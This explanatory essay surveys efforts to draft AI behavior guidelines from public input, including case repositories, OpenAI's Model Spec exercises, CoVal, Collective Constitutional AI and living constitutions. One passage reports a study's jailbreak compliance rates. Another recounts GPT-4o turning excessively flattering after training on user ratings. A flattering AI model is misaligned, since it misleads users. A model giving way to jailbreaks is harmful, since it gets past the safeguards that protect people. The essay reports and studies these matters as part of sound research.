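The team used participants' rankings of the objectives to order the final lists but not to set weights. Setting weights from them would not have been simple, because participants ranked good outcomes only against other good outcomes and bad outcomes only against other bad ones. They never compared a hopeful user with a misinformed one, for example. A ranking also gives only an order, so it doesn't show whether accuracy should count slightly more than validation or three times as much. Asking participants to choose between two responses to the message about willpower would be a more direct way to find out.

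### Building a repository of cases

The Case Law for AI Policy team starts from such choices. Its members, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe a process for collecting example requests together with judgments on how an AI should respond. They tried its early steps on legal advice:

1. The team gathered 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions.
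2. In six workshops, 20 lawyers and law students discussed which responses were appropriate and which facts affected their decision. The team calls these facts key dimensions.
3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of each case by changing one dimension at a time.
4. Members of the public would then rate responses to each case and correct versions that made no sense.

One seed case came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and wants a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 turned the last question into three cases, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company.

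The public would see five types of response to each case: a warning about a content violation, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer and a follow-up question. They would rate how appropriate each response is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. The last two ratings are predictions of the kind that Konya and colleagues warn about. Collecting them separately from the appropriateness rating is still useful, because an analyst can see whether people who reject a response expect it to cause harm or object for another reason. The paper describes this stage but reports no public ratings.

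The response types differ mainly in form, so the ratings are limited evidence of what content people want. A specific answer to the message about the tight chest could explain heart attacks or discuss only muscle tension. To produce an operational judgment, the team would have to show people responses that differ in what they tell the user.

Changing each of five dimensions in three ways for each of the 33 seeds would give 495 new cases, with five responses each, or 2,475 responses to rate. If ten people spent half a minute on each response and earned $15 an hour, the ratings would cost only about $3,100. But changing one fact at a time misses combinations. People might accept a relaxed answer for a 19-year-old with a tight chest, and for someone who has just been to the gym, but not for a 19-year-old who collapsed at the gym.

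### How a case exposes a gap

A repository also helps people who are drafting rules. In the talk that OpenAI hosted in April 2024, Kevin Feng of the Case Law team discussed the instruction to "consider both sides" of controversial political issues, using the case of a Canadian who asks how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives. The question involves four parties, so "both sides" doesn't tell the assistant what to include. A drafter could fix this by requiring a fair account of every party the user names.

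One of Feng's variations poses a harder problem. The user manages a Green Party campaign and wants help promoting its policies. Read literally, the instruction requires the assistant to include the other parties' arguments in the campaign material. Some people would welcome that as a safeguard against propaganda, while others would say that helping a party make its case is ordinary work. Somebody has to choose between these views, because better wording can't settle the disagreement.

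Seeing cases also helps experts write rules that are much more specific than an objective about the user's safety. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 19 workshops in early 2024 at which nine mental-health experts helped OpenAI design rules for chatbots. When the experts looked at example conversations, they suggested that the assistant ask how severe a user's dark thoughts are, how long they have lasted and what support the user has. One expert proposed asking users to rate how safe they feel on a scale of zero to ten.

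But the experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't see the effects of a rule they had just written. One pointed out that a rule that seems good may have unexpected consequences. So the researchers built PolicyPad, a shared editor in which a group can write a rule and immediately see how a chatbot that follows it responds to example conversations.

In a test with 22 experts in mental health and law, each group used both PolicyPad and a simpler editor that also had a chatbot following the draft. Of the statements written with PolicyPad, 40 (52%) contained ideas missing from published guidelines such as OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with 10 (18%) of those written with the simpler editor. Experts who read another group's rules found those from the two systems about equally important and agreed with them equally.

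Some of the new ideas may have come from a language model. When a group edited a response in PolicyPad, the model suggested a rule based on the edits, and the experts accepted every suggestion. Feng and colleagues counted new ideas but did not measure whether independent readers would apply the rules the same way.

Many of the new statements specified when the assistant should send a user to a human professional. One mental-health group, for example, allowed the assistant to offer empathy but wanted it to defer to a therapist once treatments such as exposure therapy came up. Lee thought it was unclear whether experts were the right people to settle a similar question. Therapists know the risks of unsupervised treatment, but a user who can't afford a therapist may see the choice differently.

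### Do cases guide a model better than rules?

A model can also use cases directly, much as a judge uses precedents. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching models to handle dangerous requests. One group of models learned to reason from detailed safety rules, and the other from a short, general principle with cases that illustrate it. Both groups learned from about 500 requests.

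The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With one type of jailbreak, a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 trained on the rules complied with 38% of the harmful requests, and the version trained on cases complied with 30%. For a second model, Deepthought, the rates were almost the same with this jailbreak (80% and 79%) but differed more with another (40% and 31%). Training on cases also left both models more willing to answer harmless questions.

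Adding text to the prompt, without any training, gave less consistent results. Detailed rules made all three models in this test less helpful. Jin and colleagues suspect that the models focused on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Cases worked better than detailed rules, but adding either made the smaller LLaMA model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

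The models had 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the best current models are probably much better at following a long document. The text with cases also had far fewer rules, so some of the benefit might have come from shortening the rules rather than adding cases. And the harmful requests were ones that a model should clearly refuse. The experiment is some evidence that examples help a model apply a norm people already agree on, but it did not test cases on which the public is divided.

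### Values tied to contexts

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team tried to make public values more specific without writing rules. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that bridging methods often favor vague comments. In their process, a chatbot asks each participant how an AI should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then writes a "values card" that lists what the participant focuses on in such a choice, for example whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. If most say yes, the two values are linked for that context, and the links form a "moral graph". A trial with 500 Americans produced 85 values and 100 links,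 and 89% of participants considered the graph fair. The cards are more informative than a word like "honesty", and a developer can look up which value people preferred in a given context. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like progress, which may have influenced the votes.

### Letting participants decide the cases

In the case repository, experts choose which facts to vary. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that this leaves out distinctions that matter to other people. For example, a lawyer might ask whether the game company's players are children, while a parent might care more about whether the game is designed to be hard to put down.

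Caputo proposes that participants first choose principles, as in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. A language model would then generate borderline cases for each principle. Participants would decide whether a given response is an example of, say, fairness, and could explain why. Their decisions would give the principle a more definite meaning, and an AI could reason from them in new cases.

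Some cases involve more than one principle. Suppose one group of participants chose "respect the user's choices", another chose "protect people in danger", and both received the message about the tight chest. Both might prefer the response that asks about an emergency, one group because it helps the user make an informed choice and the other because it could get the user to a hospital. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people accept the same result for different reasons. A developer could use the result without settling which reason is better.

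If the groups disagreed about a case, the developer would learn that they had approved the same principles without agreeing on how to apply them. The process would not resolve the dispute, but participants would know what they disagreed about and could then vote on the case or let users choose a setting.

Caputo has not tested this proposal. Removing the experts gives more influence to the model that generates the cases. If the model never produces a version in which the ache spreads to the user's jaw, which can be a sign of a heart attack, participants may not think to ask for one. Experts could check the list for missing cases without deciding how the AI should respond to them.

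The other difficulty is that no set of cases covers everything. Any new case resembles an old one in some ways and differs in others, so the model has to judge which similarities matter. Caputo wants the public to deliberate about this too. For example, participants could decide whether a user's age should ever change how seriously an assistant takes chest pain. Their answer would be a rule, though one they reached by working through cases.

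A developer could combine this approach with Chain of Alignment by looking for responses on which two expert rules conflict. Experts would estimate the likely effects of each response, and members of the public would read the estimates before choosing between the responses. Participant B from the earlier example would no longer have to guess how users react to a question about emergencies. Participant C could still vote for the direct answer, and the developer would know that the objection did not come from a misunderstanding.

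## Getting publicly drafted text into a deployed model

A finished guideline affects users only if a developer trains a model on it or puts it into a document that guides training. The grant teams controlled neither step, so whether their drafts affected users depended on OpenAI.

### What happened to the grant teams' drafts

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it into OpenAI's models. The team would also keep working with the grant teams, including by piloting their prototypes. OpenAI published the first Model Spec that May. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, it reflected the company's existing documentation, its research and experience, and work in progress. OpenAI described it as a complement to the collective alignment work, not a product of it.

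In its posts on the grant program, on how staff write the Model Spec and on its large 2025 public input exercise, OpenAI does not report that any grant team's text entered the Model Spec or a model's training. Staff may have borrowed ideas without crediting them. There is some continuity in people, since Tyna Eloundou co-wrote the January 2024 report and then worked on the 2025 exercise. But participants in that exercise judged responses to example requests, which is closer to the Case Law team's plan than to the bridging projects.

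OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update to the spec in February 2025. By then OpenAI had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It reported that early insights from the studies had directly informed some changes, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### The August 2025 exercise

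In August 2025 OpenAI published a fuller attempt to turn public input into changes to the Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where the right answer is debatable, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer, and could write their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

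To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four responses according to the spec. With GPT-5 Thinking, its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would match 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

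The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the Model Spec's wording than it may seem. OpenAI concedes that the text is "inherently underspecified" and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker interprets it. OpenAI's example is a sentence saying the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to quite different rankings. The ranker might therefore have matched people partly because it had already learned what people like. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the text would be contributing little.

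The researchers then looked for changes to the Model Spec where people and the ranker disagreed most, using two methods:

- **Automated.** A reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and reran the ranker with it. It kept proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. One version read large batches of conversations and another read one conversation at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially.
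- **Human-first.** A researcher read the responses as a whole and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But the automated method can process hundreds of thousands of rankings, more than one person could read. Its weakness is that it improves the text for one model, GPT-5 Thinking. A sentence that makes that model rank responses as people do might affect another model, or an employee, differently.

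Finally, internal reviewers weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks the data could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would enable large-scale manipulation. The research team kept rewriting the proposals during the review.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

OpenAI sorted proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Model Spec was already meant to say, and changes of principle. It warned that provisions with higher authority were less likely to change. In the Model Spec, nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system-level one. Developers or users can override the rest, and context alone can override a guideline.

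OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both summarize the announcement and describe the same three decisions. The last column gives the position in the October 2025 Model Spec.

| Proposal | Decision | October 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that political content for an unspecified or broad audience is acceptable, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Includes the new wording, in a root-level section |
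| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected for now, because of the risk of individualized targeting on a large scale | Prohibits manipulation aimed at specific individuals or demographic groups, at root level |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work | Restricts erotica at system level, and adds that OpenAI is exploring age-appropriate access |

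OwnYourAI calls the first decision "one of the adopted changes", so there were probably others. A likely candidate is an example in the October text in which the assistant agrees to write a paragraph against conversion therapy, with a note that the assistant may criticize pseudoscientific practices. This was one area where participants and the ranker disagreed, but the Model Spec does not attribute the example to the exercise.

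The adopted wording is more specific than the sentence it replaced. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content", and "general" could describe the message or its audience. With the new version, a reader can usually tell from the request whether the user has named an audience. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, but not posts that use the economic anxieties of 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain to stir anti-government feeling.

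Some requests still fall between these examples. Suppose a user wants a leaflet that explains a candidate's position on farm subsidies to farmers. Farmers are a specific audience, so the permission for broad audiences does not cover the leaflet. But the prohibition covers only content designed to manipulate, and an accurate explanation may not be manipulative, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the assistant should write it. The new text also only partly settles the case of the Green Party campaign manager in Feng's example. It lets the assistant write one-sided material for a broad audience, but OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning.

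The political wording that OpenAI adopted is a clarification, although it sits at the highest level of authority. The two proposals that OpenAI turned down would have relaxed restrictions. The erotica proposal is the more telling of the two because, according to OwnYourAI, the participants' view matched what OpenAI already intended, and the company still postponed the change.

### Judging cases first and writing the text afterward

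Collective Dialogues began with statements from the public and ended with a vote on the finished clauses. OpenAI's 2025 exercise reversed this order of work. The public judged responses to particular requests, and researchers and models worked out the general text.

Asking people to rank four responses avoids one source of platitudes, because they can't satisfy both sides by endorsing a vague sentence. If they disagree about how to answer the message about the tight chest, their rankings will differ.

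The drawback is that many rules fit the same judgments. Suppose most people prefer a short answer that asks about an emergency to several paragraphs on stress. A drafter could infer that the assistant should ask about emergencies whenever symptoms might be life-threatening, that it should ask a question before giving any medical explanation, or just that it should be brief. People's written reasons help narrow the options, but OpenAI admits that deciding whether comments on one conversation support a general rule "is not an exact science". It says that finding out would require going back to people with the proposed change and its effects on the model.

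OpenAI did not do this, so participants never approved the final wording. Participants also judged each prompt separately, so they did not weigh, for example, adult users' access to erotica against children's safety. And the company controlled the agenda because it chose the prompts. OpenAI lists all three as limitations. It also focused on preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements between participants, which bridging methods try to address, for future research.

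A vote on the final wording would not have been expensive. The Collective Dialogues team spent about $6 per participant on recruitment, so recruiting 1,000 voters might have cost about $6,000.

### Criteria for a single prompt

In January 2026, OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains the criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt. Language models removed unusable criteria, such as an instruction to be neutral and also take a side, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that do not conflict with one another.

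Many of these criteria are very specific. For example, one criterion for answering whether a universal basic income would help the US economy is to cite pilot programs and academic studies. But the assistant can't rely on a criterion written for one prompt when it answers a different one.

The shorter version also shows that a dispute can be lost even from text about a single case. One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full set of criteria, participants on average favored both stating a clear moral objection to discrimination and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which an assistant can hardly do together. The shorter version includes neither criterion. It has the assistant warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job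 advertising aimed only at men. These four instructions are useful, but they leave open whether the assistant should criticize the manager.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank three responses to each of a selection of 140 prompts. Individual participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with the combined ranking of all participants was about 75%. The criteria therefore reflect the group's preferences to some extent but are a poor guide to any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a way to study disagreement and diagnose models, not as OpenAI policy.

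### From the Model Spec to the model

Adopting new text does not immediately change a model's behavior. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of its models. Training can lag behind an update, miss unusual situations, or accidentally teach behavior the text prohibits.

The last of these happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, the Model Spec already discouraged this, but OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings were also public input, from far more people than any dialogue, and rewarding them made the model follow the written rule less closely. The ratings record whether users liked an answer at the time, and people can enjoy flattery that they would vote against as a policy.

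Companies do correct the text they use, however. OpenAI says it regularly revises the Model Spec to fix ambiguities that lead to different behavior. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible, especially when staff write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to agree on specific text, but it is probably easier for colleagues with plenty of time than for strangers in a one-hour session.

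### A model trained on a public constitution

At least one model has been trained on text that the public wrote and ranked by agreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used a modified version of Polis to have 1,002 US adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

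The researchers turned this into a constitution in several steps:

1. They removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead. "Never sexually harass", for example, became a full sentence about the AI and its users.
2. They ranked the rest with the Polis formula, which multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups. Polis had found two groups.
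3. They split the top statements into separate ideas and stopped at 95, the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements so that no idea would count more because many people had submitted it.

The finished document had 75 principles. Constitutional AI has a model compare two answers, so the principles must be in comparative form. For instance, an instruction never to harass users would become an instruction to choose the answer that harasses the user less. The model can always compare two answers this way, but the principle no longer sets a limit that no answer may cross.

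The cut-off corresponded to a score of 0.723. With two groups, reaching that score requires at least 72% agreement in each, and 85% in both if they agree equally. This is a higher bar than the bridging agreement of 0.6 in the vaccine example from Collective Dialogues. The researchers chose the cut-off to match the public text to the length of a company document, not because they thought a principle needs that much agreement. They matched the lengths because they hadn't adapted their training method and wanted a fair comparison.

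The moderators also removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, judging it irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to do so. That made sense in 2023, but for an AI agent that can send email, whether to report illegal activity would be one of the more important questions to put to the public.

Many of the principles would fail the audit described earlier. For example, one merged statement asks the AI to assist users and provide information in "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner", and nobody would defend the opposite. Merging two popular statements of this kind adds length without adding specificity.

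The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and, on contentious topics, tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. Anthropic's December 2023 memo on *Collective Constitutional AI* estimates that the two constitutions shared about half their values. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

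General text can thus change a model's behavior even if independent readers could not use it to agree on a verdict. But the participants did not choose all the effects. They voted for objectivity, and training turned this into a tendency to reframe contentious questions, which some of them might dislike. The two constitutions also differed in style and repetition (Anthropic's uses the word "harmless" six times), which could partly explain the drop in bias. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, so they could not trace a change in behavior to a particular principle.

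The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. But Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, so a small part of what the public wrote did reach a deployed model. Anthropic's 2026 constitution consists largely of explanations instead of a list, so a publicly written sentence would now be harder to insert without rewriting the reasoning around it.

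### Constitutions for smaller communities

CIP later tried the same approach with groups that share a particular need. CIP's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets a community propose principles, vote on them in Polis, and keep those with high support in every opinion group as its constitution. The AI analyzes each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft, and refines it before the user sees it. Because this doesn't require retraining, the text is easy to change and works with models that the community did not build.

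One partner community, the Second Life Project, serves people returning to society after long prison terms. Its members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can relay conversations to parole agents, so the usual advice to talk to a therapist could put them at risk. Their constitution requires the AI to always prioritize contacting a lawyer over contacting a parole officer. This rule is operational, and writing it did not require an expert. CIP thinks outside experts would have been unlikely to identify the need for it.

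The other two communities, Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian digital influencers, asked for qualities such as respect for Nigeria's cultural and religious norms and the use of local examples to explain technology. CIP reports that people often name abstract values before concrete needs, and that agreeing on "be fair" is much easier than defining what it means for an AI's behavior. It suggests starting from prompts that existing models get wrong.

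All three communities finished their constitutions, but members did not use the resulting chatbots much. CIP's explanation is that people mostly use AI alone and can get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by asking. It concludes that collective rules matter most where an individual can't opt out, such as when a hospital uses AI for triage or a school district gives thousands of students the same tutor.

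### Keeping disagreement in the document

*Living constitutions*, the University of Southern Denmark's proposal for national AI models, addresses what to do when the public doesn't agree. In its example, Denmark, a committee of developers and citizens would label each provision settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if nobody has a material objection, contested if people still disagree after informed discussion, and underdetermined if the committee deliberately leaves the question for later, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

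For a contested provision, the document would include a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than facts and comes from an identifiable group of people. The same committee would write all versions, because a separate body might draft the minority's text badly.

The dispute over the chest message might qualify. The main version could be to ask about an emergency first, and the minority version to answer the question about stress first. Both are specific, so the committee would not have to find a sentence that satisfies everyone. The model still has to reply, though, and how it does so matters more than the label to someone who may be having a heart attack. The proposal lists several options, such as presenting both positions, using the main version as a default, or deferring to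 a human, and leaves the choice to whoever trains or deploys the model.

The researchers tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens acted in bad faith, either by proposing harmful provisions or by flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded when up to 55% of citizens proposed harmful provisions, and when up to 80% only made false claims.

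These results depend heavily on the assumption that all developers are honest. When bad-faith citizens made up at least 75% of the population and used a mixture of tactics, nearly every adopted provision was harmful if developers held 25% of the seats, and harmless if they held 75%. In effect, the simulation shows that a committee is safe if enough of its members are assumed to be trustworthy. It does not cover developers who ignore the citizens, a practice the researchers call participation washing and admit is hard to prevent by design.

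The simulation also had only harmful and harmless provisions, so a constitution made entirely of harmless platitudes would get a perfect score. The congestion it found may be more practically relevant. Even with no bad-faith citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run, because the committee could review only 20 items per round while citizens submitted 20 new proposals plus their claims of disagreement.

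### What a developer has to decide beforehand

*Living constitutions* uses the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have. The lowest forms are exercises staged to legitimize decisions officials have already made. Consultation is in the middle. Officials are free to ignore it, and Arnstein called it tokenism. At the top, citizens share or hold authority. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was consultation. Consultation can still improve a text, as the political wording shows, but participants should know in advance that they are only being consulted.

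A developer first has to decide which questions are open to the public. It could name the sections of its guidelines that the public may change and how high in the order of authority those changes can reach. If it opens only the lowest level, it will mostly get advice on tone and format, but the public's disagreements with OpenAI were about provisions near the top. Announcing the limits early would keep people from writing statements that moderators then discard.

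The developer also has to decide who can override the result, and on what grounds. The risk of large-scale political targeting, for example, is a legitimate ground, because someone comparing four letters to one voter can't see what a million such letters would do. A conflict with a product plan is a weaker ground. The developer could promise to adopt any clause with at least 70% support in every segment unless its safety staff identify a specific risk in writing. Without such a commitment, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is following the public or adopting only the changes it already wanted.

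Companies also owe participants reasons for rejecting their proposals. OpenAI explained its decisions on both proposals it rejected and published its data, which it didn't have to do. A good explanation would also state what evidence could reverse the decision and when the company will reconsider it. It is hard to hold a company to a promise of "more research" without a date. If staff change the wording during review, they should send the new version back to participants with a few cases where the two versions give different results.

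Lastly, the developer needs a date by which its models should follow the new text, and a way to check that they do. It could exclude from training some of the cases that participants judged, then ask new participants to compare the old and updated models' answers to those cases.
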